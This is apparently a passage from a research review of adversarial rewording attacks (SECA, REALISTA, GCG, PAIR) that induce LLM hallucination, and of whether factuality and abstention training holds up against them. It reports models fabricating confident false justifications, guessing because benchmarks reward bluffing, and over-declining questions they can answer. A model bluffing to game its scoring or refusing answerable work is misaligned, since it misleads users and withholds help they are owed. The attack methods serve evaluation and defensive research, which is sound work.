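The remaining rewordings go to a feasibility checker, GPT-4.1-Mini. Given the original question, the new one and the correct answer, it checks that the two questions are equivalent and that the rewording adds nothing new and omits nothing essential. The three strongest candidates go into the next round. The search runs for at most 30 rounds, so it can try up to 270 rewordings of a single question. The search needs only gray-box access, so it also works on commercial models that expose their probabilities.

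In one published example, the attack reworded a question about 24 = 2p as a question about doubling p. The target model correctly chose 12 for the original but 8 for the rewording, which it justified with a string of false equalities from 24/2 through 12/2 and 6/1 to 8. Liang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found that the explanation was false or misrepresented the question.

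The format contributes to such failures. The prompt lists four options, describes the model as the world's best expert in the subject, and ends where the letter of the correct option should go. The model has no option to decline, and it has to commit to a letter before it explains anything. If it happens to pick the wrong letter, it can go on to justify a mistake that it might have avoided by working through the problem first. SECA's results therefore can't show whether a model trained to abstain would have recognised its uncertainty and declined.

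Liang and colleagues sampled the models' replies at random and reported how often at least one try succeeded out of 1, 10 or 30. Averaging their results equally across 16 subjects separates the effect of rewording from the effect of trying again.

| Target model | Original wording, 1 try | Original wording, 30 tries | SECA wording, 1 try | SECA wording, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 55.8% | 28.8% | 82.6% |
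| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.6% | 5.0% | 24.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 27.6% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, much of the 82.6% comes from repetition, since asking each original question 30 times produced at least one hallucination for more than half of them. GPT-4o-Mini almost never failed on the original wording, even in 30 tries, but failed on 18.1% of the questions in a single try with SECA's wording. This is stronger evidence that wording matters, though the search had already selected the most damaging wording it could find.

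Subjects that require reasoning were generally more vulnerable than those that depend on recalling facts. In 30 tries, SECA succeeded against GPT-4o-Mini on 46% of mathematics questions but only 7% of those on international law. Its rewordings were usually longer than the originals and had a more varied vocabulary. Extra words may make it harder for a model to identify the problem it has to solve, even when it has the knowledge it needs. If so, training a model to recognise gaps in its knowledge may not help much against this kind of failure.

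Liang and colleagues also ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient search similar to Yao and colleagues' method, on a subset of the questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on only 9.9% of questions within 30 tries, compared with 63.5% for the original questions without any attack. GCG began by adding a string of gibberish that made the target letter less probable, and the search never recovered the lost probability. The low rate reflects this problem with the attack and isn't evidence that the model is robust. If a factuality-trained model withstood GCG, that might not be evidence of robustness either.

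SECA can choose only among sentences that its proposer writes. *REALISTA* (2026) describes a search over a larger space. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, which, unlike words, a program can change gradually. Earlier attacks that changed these numbers often ended with values that matched no valid rewording, so turning them back into text gave a different question.

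REALISTA generates a set of valid rewordings of the question and finds the direction in which each one shifts the model's internal representation. It then searches for the combination of these directions that is most effective at making the model fabricate. In a hypothetical example, one rewording might make a sentence conditional and another might replace a common verb with a rare one. SECA would test each reworded sentence as a whole, while REALISTA could apply most of the first change and a little of the second, then convert the result back into words. Because the search uses only directions from valid rewordings, the resulting text is more likely to keep the question's meaning.

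On open-weight models, REALISTA matched or outperformed earlier attacks that use realistic wordings. It also made large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, hallucinate in free-form answers. Earlier realistic attacks had failed in that setting, which supports the suspicion that SECA succeeded partly because of its multiple-choice format. *REALISTA* reports hallucinations from commercial models as well. Neither reasoning first nor answering in an open format therefore fully protects a model.

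### Turning a model away from its evidence

Many chatbots answer from documents they retrieve, so the relevant fact is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it. Sharma and colleagues tested whether rewording the question could make a model depart from such documents. They assumed the system retrieved the same documents for every wording. This isolates the model's own errors, but a real system might also retrieve different documents when the wording changes.

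The researchers adapted several existing attacks. GCG and a simplified AutoDAN replaced individual words with plausible alternatives and discarded any sentence whose meaning seemed to have changed too much. PAIR used one language model to rewrite the question and two others to judge the result. It rewarded rewordings that scored high for hallucination and heavily penalized any that changed the meaning. SRA kept the question intact and added up to three tokens at the end. They also made two versions of SECA, one guided by the target model's probabilities and the other by a judge that read only the target's replies.

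On five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the GCG attack turned at most 27% of originally faithful answers into unfaithful ones, and AutoDAN at most 11%. The probability-guided version of SECA turned 15% to 61%, depending on the model and the test. More access to the model didn't guarantee a stronger attack. On ANAH-v2, a general-knowledge test, GCG never succeeded against Qwen3-4B despite full access to its weights, while PAIR, which used only the model's replies, succeeded on 18% of questions.

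Against five commercial models, the version of SECA that read only replies had the following success rates.

| Target model | ANAH-v2 (general) | FailSafeQA (finance) | FaithEval (false documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 10.0% | 16.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.0% | 16.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.0% | 25.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.0% | 25.0% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.0% | 51.1% | 57.1% |

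The highest rates come from FaithEval, which supplies deliberately false documents and counts a model as unfaithful if it ignores them and states the real fact. Some of the recorded failures are therefore true answers. FaithEval fairly tests whether a model follows its sources, which matters to a company whose private documents contradict common belief. The other two tests better show how often rewording leads a model into error, and their rates range from 10% to 51%.

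Many successful attacks also didn't produce a fabrication. When the search could use the target's probabilities, its objective was to make the reply "Unable to answer" more likely, which meant getting the model to decline a question that its documents do answer. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label the failures, and each failure could have more than one label. For the probability-guided version of SECA, 56.4% of the successes involved refusing, hedging or claiming a lack of information, while 5.9% involved unsupported or fabricated content. For the version guided only by replies, the figures were 22.7% and 10.7%, and the most common label was faulty reasoning, at 28.7%.

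The true rate of fabrication is probably between 10.7% and the overall success rates. The 10.7% leaves out some hallucinations, because a model that misreads a table or draws an invalid conclusion may also state something false. The overall success rates are too high because they include refusals.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the attack to test factuality training. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" might decline to answer a confusing question, and the test would count that as a success for the attacker. Training could then appear to make the model more vulnerable when it had actually replaced fabrications with abstentions.

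Sharma and colleagues had every model output its most probable token at each step, which removes the random variation that inflated some of the SECA results. They found no consistent relation between a model's size and its vulnerability. However, they tested mostly small models that don't reason at length before answering, and leave open whether larger reasoning models would fail the same way.

### Whether the meaning survives

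Rewording a question to attack a model is informative only if the correct answer stays the same. *The Illusionist's Prompt* reports a similarity of only 0.66 between original and attacked questions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A good paraphrase can share few words with the original, so this score doesn't prove that the meaning changed. But making a question less concrete tends to remove details. A question about the capital of Australia might become one about the country's main city. Sydney would then be a reasonable answer, but a grader using the original answer key would mark it wrong.

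High similarity wouldn't show that two wordings are equivalent either, since 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p look almost the same. Liang and colleagues use a stricter equivalence check and report almost no equivalence errors among SECA's final wordings. But they measured those errors with the same checker that had filtered the wordings, so the rate was bound to be close to zero.

The checker accepted every rewording that either of two human judges considered equivalent, but one judge agreed with only 77% of its acceptances and the other with only 68%. If the same proportions applied to the successful attacks, GPT-4o-Mini's failure rate of 18.1% in a single try would fall to between 12% and 14%.

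The correction might need to be larger, because the search favours rewordings that the checker wrongly accepted. A rewording that subtly changes the question is especially likely to draw a different answer, and the search selects for different answers. In a series of candidates published by Liang and colleagues, the first question is about the "wild progenitor" of maize. The last drops the word "wild" and asks which historical plant people acknowledge as the ancestor of modern maize. An early cultivated variety would arguably answer the last question but not the first. Checks on a random sample of rewordings would miss this effect, so people need to inspect the rewordings that succeeded.

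Sharma and colleagues asked two people to apply the same criteria as their judge to 150 examples drawn from different models, attacks and tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people's kappas with the judge were 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two questions were equivalent, and 0.80 and 0.86 on whether a reply was a hallucination. Judging the answer thus seems easier than judging whether the question has changed. The researchers also counted SRA's added tokens as preserving meaning, reasoning that so few tokens add no content, though they acknowledge that this makes SRA hard to compare with true rewordings.

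### Judges, searches and everyday use

Language models also judge whether most of these attacks succeed. GPT-4o scored the answers in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, including those attributed to GPT-4o itself, though the researchers collected human scores as a check. Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as both a judge and a target, and found no sign that it favoured its own replies. In SECA, one of the human annotators agreed with the judge about hallucination in 88% of cases. Errors on this scale are too small to explain the larger effects, but could account for a difference of a few points between two models.

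A before-and-after test depends most on the judge making the same errors on both models. If it wrongly marks 5% of all replies as hallucinations both before and after training, subtracting one rate from the other removes the error. But factuality training often makes a model hedge more or write less, and a judge that scores hedged answers differently could create an apparent improvement or hide a real one. Using a judge to guide a search adds another risk because the search may find replies that the judge misclassifies as well as replies that are false.

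Even with perfect judges, a search doesn't measure how often ordinary users get false answers. Suppose that each rewording of a question has a chance q of causing a fabrication, and that a search tries n of them independently. The chance that it finds at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A search can succeed on most questions even when a single rewording rarely causes a fabrication. If q is 1% and the search tries 270 rewordings, the most SECA can try, it would succeed on 93% of questions. A user who asked once in their own words would get a fabrication 1% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, because real rewordings aren't independent and SECA builds each round on the best from the previous round.

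Rare failures may still matter. If a million people ask a chatbot the same question in different words, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 fabricated answers. Someone who wants a false statement to screenshot, or who wants to find a weakness in a company's product, needs only one wording that makes the model fabricate.

Testers could measure both kinds of risk with the same tools. They could use SECA's proposer to generate a hundred rewordings of a question, then have people remove those that change its meaning. The average failure rate across the remaining rewordings estimates how often ordinary users would see failures, and the highest rate for any one rewording indicates what a modest search could find. Testing a model this way before and after factuality training would show whether training lowers the average, the worst case or both.

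## Three views on whether the training is a durable fix

Few tests have compared how models respond to attack before and after factuality training, so predictions about whether the training will hold up rest largely on arguments about why models fabricate. Some researchers blame the way developers score models and expect better scoring to fix the problem. Others find that how readily a model declines to answer depends on the prompt, which suggests that a new wording could undo the training. Still others argue that some prompt will always make a model fabricate, so developers also need safeguards outside the model.

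### Fabrication as a product of incentives

Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that a model that does this well will make errors even if the text contains none. The proof links writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Apart from small correction terms, it gives:

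rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthdays. This bound assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

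Later training can break the link by teaching a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of the work concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep fabricating because they are graded like students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some guess always has a chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines are graded this way. Students learn outside school that bluffing can hurt them, but developers keep choosing models by their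 benchmark scores.

The case for better rewards can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A pretrained model has usable information about which of its answers are likely to be right.
2. Scoring that gives nothing for abstaining makes guessing the best policy, and developers train and select models by such scores.
3. Scoring that penalises wrong answers makes declining the best policy whenever the model's chance of being right is below a threshold.
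4. Training finds a policy close to the best one, and the model applies it to new questions.
5. Therefore, a better reward will teach a general habit of declining when unsure.

The first premise is well supported. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Wei and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model hallucinated less and abstained more when they took the majority answer from more samples. They conclude that their three-valued reward teaches a model to genuinely recognize the limits of its knowledge.

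Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the second premise with four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This check reduced wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated in the prompt how they would score abstentions and errors. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

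The fourth premise is the weakest. The proofs identify the best policy for a given score, but they don't show that training will find it or that a model will follow it when the wording changes. Kalai and colleagues themselves list unfamiliar prompts, such as asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, as a separate source of errors. In their 2026 tests, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. These models had already been trained and were responding to instructions, so the result doesn't show how a model trained with those penalties would behave.

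### Declining as a habit tied to familiar prompts

The opposing argument starts from the limits of the training data. Its supporters have mostly reported particular failures rather than a general theory, but their findings suggest the following case:

1. Fine-tuning rewards a model for its replies to a limited set of prompts, mostly plainly worded questions.
2. Several different habits would earn the same reward on those prompts. A model could decline when its confidence is low, or it could decline when a question resembles those it got wrong in training.
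3. These habits lead to different replies when the wording changes, and training on plain questions doesn't determine which one the model learns.
4. Therefore, a model that declines reliably on clean prompts may fabricate again under other wordings.

*The Illusionist's Prompt* notes that methods for improving factuality address only normal user inputs. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that R-Tuning's relabelled training questions limit how well it generalises. In their tests, R-Tuning reduced hallucinations on CRAG as a whole, but on questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", it raised the hallucination rate from 39.8% to 43.7%.

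This is a before-and-after comparison, though it compares types of question rather than rewordings of the same question. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 103 questions, so the difference is only four questions. It is safer to conclude that R-Tuning's benefit disappeared on these questions than that training made the model worse. TruthRL's rate on them was 16.5%, so the problem may be R-Tuning rather than factuality training in general.

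Whether a finished model abstains can also depend heavily on the prompt, as with the physician's demand for pain scores. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, models declined questions they could answer, so they must sometimes have been reacting to something other than missing knowledge. But some prompt changes have little effect, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with stated penalties.

Supporters of better rewards can reply that a model should sometimes respond to such changes. Kalai and colleagues want a reliable model to guess when its instructions call for it and abstain otherwise, much as people guess more in exams than in everyday life. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' model behaved correctly when it stopped abstaining after they told it to give its best guess. Failures are more serious when the prompt gives the model no good reason to guess, as with a neutral rewording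 or a false claim. The physician's demand is a mixed case because it could justify a number marked as a guess but not a confident one.

### Fine-tuning as one layer among several

A third group of researchers doubts that any training could close every gap. Their argument is:

1. For any model, some inputs lead to false output.
2. Neither further training nor the model's own checks can remove all of them.
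3. People who search for such inputs can find them.
4. Therefore, fine-tuning can only be one layer of protection, alongside retrieval, outside checks and human review.

Yao and colleagues argue that hallucinations are a form of adversarial example, an input changed in a way that a person would barely notice but that makes a model get it wrong. On this view, hallucination is not a defect that developers can repair.

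Their theorem concerns a single attention block, a component that combines information from different positions in the prompt. Its output is a weighted average of values computed from the tokens' representations:

output = Σ aⱼ V(eⱼ), where Σ aⱼ = 1

Suppose an attacker changes every representation eⱼ to that of a chosen token t. Every value in the average is then V(t), so the output is V(t) regardless of the weights. The proof is sound, but the attack it describes amounts to replacing the whole prompt with copies of one token. The proof doesn't cover a complete model or a small change that preserves a question's meaning. Yao and colleagues also adjusted the representations fed into the complete Vicuna-7B model and made it output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Someone typing into a chatbot can't make such adjustments, so the argument that real wordings can do the same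 depends on search experiments, not the theorem.

### What the inevitability theorem proves

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a more general proof. They treat a model as a computer program that finishes and gives an output for every input. They assume a "formal world" in which a computable function f assigns exactly one correct output to each input. The model may be trained on any finite number of correct examples. It hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

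The proof lists all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then chooses f so that each model is wrong on the input with the same number. An invented example with two possible outputs, A and B, shows the method.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of h₀ | A | B | A |
| Output of h₁ | B | B | A |
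| Output of h₂ | A | A | A |
| Correct output, f | B | A | B |

The diagonal from top left reads A, B, A, so f takes the opposite values. With more possible outputs, f can differ on each input from every model listed up to that point, so each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. A single model also counts as a list, so the theorem implies that for every computable model, there is some computable world in which it hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

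The proof defines the correct answers based on the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that a given model fails in the real world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. They also give examples of tasks that exceed a model's computing power, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so for large n no existing model has time to write them all. But a model could decline the request, and few users would call that a fabrication.

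The theorem differs from the practical question mainly in how it treats declining to answer. Read literally, the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless f makes it the correct output. Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. The second point implies little. For example, Kalai and colleagues' calculator program answers "3 + 8" with 11, so on that question it hallucinates only in a world where the correct answer isn't 11. If "I don't know" is acceptable for every question, the theorem no longer holds, because a model that always declines makes no errors.

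A separate reply is that the failures can be made rare. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which every possible model fails in the same world. They then argue that the theorem doesn't matter in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many prompts, but hardly any user would notice. They also prove that suitable training can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and knowledge of how long prompts tend to be.

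Their guarantee assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it could require an impossibly large amount of data. It also applies to prompts that arrive with fixed probabilities, as they roughly do in ordinary use, and offers much less protection against someone searching for the rare prompts on which the model fails. Neither theorem shows how many attempts an attacker would need.

### Whether outside layers help

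Cossio takes Xu and colleagues' theorem to mean that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations, with retrieval and human intervention as essential aids. Xu and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply when a model receives information about the correct answers from outside its training, such as from a database. This doesn't prove that such a model will avoid hallucinating. The theorem still applies when a second language model is added, because Xu and colleagues treat a group of models as one larger model.

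Safeguards outside the model, such as search, also have weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring by accuracy still rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer. Sharma and colleagues found that changes in wording can lead a model to depart from the right documents even when they are in the prompt.

Layers also protect less when they fail together. Suppose a model fabricates in 5% of replies and a checker misses 20% of those fabrications. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the fabrication, false answers reach the user in 1% of replies. But an attacker who can test prompts against the whole system will look for ones that defeat both the model and the checker. Layers are still worthwhile if trained models sometimes fabricate and outside checks catch some of the fabrications. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem that hallucination is inevitable, and supporters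 of better rewards could also accept it.

### Where the views part

The disagreement starts with what a model learns from factuality training. If a better reward trains the model to use its own confidence, the additional questions it declines should mainly be ones it would have answered wrongly. If training instead makes the model less likely to answer in general, or ties its refusals to superficial features of a question, it will also decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

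The views also differ on what happens when a user applies pressure, asserts something false or keeps arguing through a long conversation. If training taught the model a general habit of declining when unsure, most of the benefit should remain, with a retained gain near 1. If the habit is tied to familiar prompts, much of the benefit should disappear, and the retained gain could fall to zero or below.

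Finally, they disagree about whether more training can remove the remaining failures. Supporters of better rewards would expect training on successful attacks to make new ones rarer and harder to find. Yao and colleagues' account implies that new searches would keep finding others. Even if training against attacks works, later fine-tuning for another purpose might undo it.

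## Does training teach a model what it knows, or only to decline more often?

Factuality training can improve a model's internal signal of whether an answer is likely to be right, or it can leave that signal unchanged and raise the confidence threshold for answering. Either change reduces fabrication on clean prompts, but a prompt can undo a higher threshold more easily than a better signal.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and fabricates whenever it answers one of the others. In the invented figures below, training either raises the model's threshold for answering or improves its signal of which answers it knows. A pressure prompt then lowers every model's threshold to the same low level.

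| Model | Known questions declined, clean prompts | Fabrications, clean prompts | Fabrications under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Raised threshold | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Better signal | 2 | 10 | 25 |

The two trained models fabricate equally often on clean prompts. Under pressure, the model with the raised threshold does no better than the untrained one, so its retained gain is 0. The model with the better signal has a retained gain of 15 / 20, or 0.75.

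Real prompts may be less drastic than the example. If pressure lowered every threshold by the same amount, instead of to the same level, a raised threshold would keep some of its benefit. A better signal can also fail if it works only on wordings that resemble the training questions. Still, counting the correct answers lost on clean prompts is one way to tell the two apart without an attack. In the example, the model lost 13 correct answers with the raised threshold and none with the better signal.

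### Questions that name the candidate answers

Wei and colleagues reported separate results for CRAG's comparison questions, which name the candidate answers. Earlier research had linked this format to hallucination.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, all CRAG questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 10.7% | 39.8% | 43.5% |
| R-Tuning | 50.5% | 5.8% | 43.7% | 33.1% |
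| TruthRL | 68.9% | 14.6% | 16.5% | 19.4% |

Treating the comparison questions as the attack and the full test as the clean condition gives:

R-Tuning: (39.8 − 43.7) / (43.5 − 33.1) = −3.9 / 10.4 ≈ −0.4

TruthRL: (39.8 − 16.5) / (43.5 − 19.4) = 23.3 / 24.1 ≈ 0.97

On these figures, R-Tuning, which relabels training questions, lost all of its benefit, while TruthRL, which rewards abstaining over fabricating, kept nearly all of it. Wei and colleagues don't name the set-up for the comparison questions, so the calculation assumes that both sets of results come from Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents. Using the full-test rates without documents would give about −0.8 for R-Tuning and 0.83 for TruthRL, which supports the same conclusion.

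Both ratios are uncertain because there were only about 103 comparison questions. If the rates are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the retained gain is about −1.7 to 0.9 for R-Tuning and about 0.5 to 1.5 for TruthRL. TruthRL very probably kept a good part of its benefit, but R-Tuning might have too.

Nobody searched for wordings that would make these models fail, so the result is about a naturally awkward type of question rather than an optimised attack. The questions may not even have been especially awkward for the untrained model, which hallucinated slightly less on them than on CRAG as a whole.

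TruthRL also improved here mostly by answering more questions correctly. Compared with the untrained model, it gave 24 fewer wrong answers, 20 more correct answers and only four more abstentions. Training for accuracy alone might have achieved much of this, but the comparison doesn't include the model trained with the two-valued reward. The result is encouraging about TruthRL's robustness, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to recognise what it doesn't know.

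On the subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% on the full test. A uniform tendency to decline would have produced similar rates on both.

The model was less selective on questions of intermediate difficulty. Across the full test, it failed to give a correct answer 43.4% of the time and abstained in only 55% of those cases. Its remaining fabrications must therefore fall largely on questions that at least some of the other models could answer. An attacker would probably succeed most often on these questions, because a small change in wording could determine whether the model abstains or fabricates.

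### Which answers the abstentions replace

When Wei and colleagues gave the models no documents, training mostly changed whether the models answered, not what they knew. The results therefore show whether the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. If a model had declined more questions at random, the answers it gave up would have been wrong as often as its answers overall before training.

| Model and training | Fall in correct answers | Fall in hallucinations | Wrong answers' share of the fall | Share expected from random declining |
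|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 1.4 points | 28.2 points | 95% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 14.3 points | 5.0 points | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 5.7 points | 39.4 points | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 16.1 points | 26.2 points | 62% | 61% |

TruthRL was highly selective on both models. R-Tuning looks no better than random on Qwen and worse than random on Llama, but much of this apparently indiscriminate declining was damage from fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without any "I don't know" labels, lowered Llama's correct answers from 40.1% to 28.9%. Compared with that model, R-Tuning had 3.1 points fewer correct answers and 31.6 points fewer hallucinations. R-Tuning therefore seems to have taught some recognition of what the model knows, though less than TruthRL did.

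*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports a poorer result from fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 4B to abstain. The model declined 63.7% of the questions it should have declined, but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, a precision the paper calls near-random. The paper also reports that fine-tuning the model on facts cut its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%.

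### Better abstention or a different trade-off

A model can be selective about which questions it declines when they are the kind it trained on, and much less selective on other kinds. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DECLINECRAFT* with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could use their own knowledge and passages from the game's wiki as of March 31, 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concerned later additions to the game, so the right response was to admit not knowing.

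One of the unanswerable questions was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper. Without passages, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight (the correct number is four). Qwen3 32B, given the passages, answered that the item didn't exist and so provided zero points. The researchers don't count such denials as correct abstentions, because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist.

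They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Two came from Trust-Align, which uses preference optimisation to teach a model to answer only from retrieved documents.

| Model | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
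| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% |

After Trust-Align training, accuracy on the questions the models still answered barely changed for the smaller model and fell slightly for the larger one. It would have risen if the training had taught the models which questions they could answer, because they would have declined the ones they tended to get wrong. Before this training, the 3B model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions it later declined, compared with 49.1% overall, so those questions were only slightly harder than average.

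Thakur and colleagues describe this as movement along a trade-off curve. The curve shows the highest rate of correct abstention that any of their 40 other configurations reached while attempting at least a given share of answerable questions. A model that declines more readily moves along the curve, abstaining correctly more often but attempting fewer answerable questions, while a model that better separates what it knows from what it doesn't could move beyond it. All three fine-tuned models ended up on or near the curve. But the curve connects different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model's threshold for declining changed.

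The third model, Abstain-R1 3B, was trained with reinforcement learning and did somewhat better. It abstained correctly on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Much of its improvement came from its special prompt template, which alone brought the untrained model to 75.7% correct abstention and 75.9% attempts. With the same template, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than three. That trade-off is much better than Trust-Align's, and it suggests that fine-tuning can do more than make a model decline more often.

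Thakur and colleagues caution that their test differs from the tasks these models were trained for. Trust-Align teaches a model to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. But the search retrieved the relevant passage for 91% of answerable questions, so Trust-Align's stricter rule would justify few of its refusals. Most of them seem more likely to result from the model failing to carry the rule over to new material.

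A prompt can produce a similar shift without any training. When the researchers instructed six ordinary open-weight models to answer only from the supplied passage, the models declined 93–99% of a sample of unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of answerable ones, up from 5–19% under the usual prompt. If one instruction can make a model this reluctant, another might reverse the reluctance that comes from training. The researchers didn't test this, because they ran Trust-Align with a single prompt.

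Extra context in a prompt seems to make it harder for a model to detect that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Each DeclineCraft question opens with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, while the models attempted almost the same share of answerable questions. The test used ordinary models, so it is unclear whether abstention training would reduce this effect.

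### What other stages of training do to abstention

If training only made models more or less willing to answer, it should affect all kinds of unanswerable questions similarly. *AbstentionBench* can test this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on false premises, and others omit a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.

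The researchers tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. But during supervised fine-tuning, it became much less likely to abstain on questions with missing context. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few examples of this kind. The pattern fits the view that models learn to decline particular types of question, although Tülu's training was meant to make the model generally useful, not specifically more factual.

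The next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered abstention. Training for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were fine-tuned from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

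Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. In those cases, the model had at least some information about the gap in its knowledge and answered anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without much loss of precision. This also suggests that the models had more information about their limits than they used by default.

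The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, but Thakur and colleagues found a related effect in newer ones. When models had no documents, switching on reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention for eight of 13 models and raised it for none. In more than half of the cases where a correct abstention was lost, the model instead claimed, without support, that the item in the question didn't exist. With documents, the effect varied, and most of the Qwen3 models abstained correctly more often when they reasoned.

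### Abstaining because the option is there

Training can also lead a model to decline questions for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* describes an experiment with 1,000 logic questions, each giving enough facts to judge whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered the accuracy of three commercial models by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two question sets.

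When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But the same extra option had little effect on four ordinary multiple-choice tests, so the problem may be specific to true-or-false questions or to this kind of logic.

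The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained and removed the extra option. The models answered about 66% correctly, which the paper presents as evidence that they could have answered all along. Guessing would give 50%, however. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, an accuracy of 66% would mean they knew only about a third:

0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66

The models also scored lower on these questions than on the full set, where they averaged about 79% without the extra option. They chose "Unknown" more often on problems with more steps, and far more often on questions whose facts didn't settle the answer, so their abstentions did reflect difficulty to some extent. Abstaining at 66% accuracy would be a mistake under TruthRL's reward, which makes answering worthwhile above 50%, but not under a penalty of three points per wrong answer, which raises the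 threshold to 75%.

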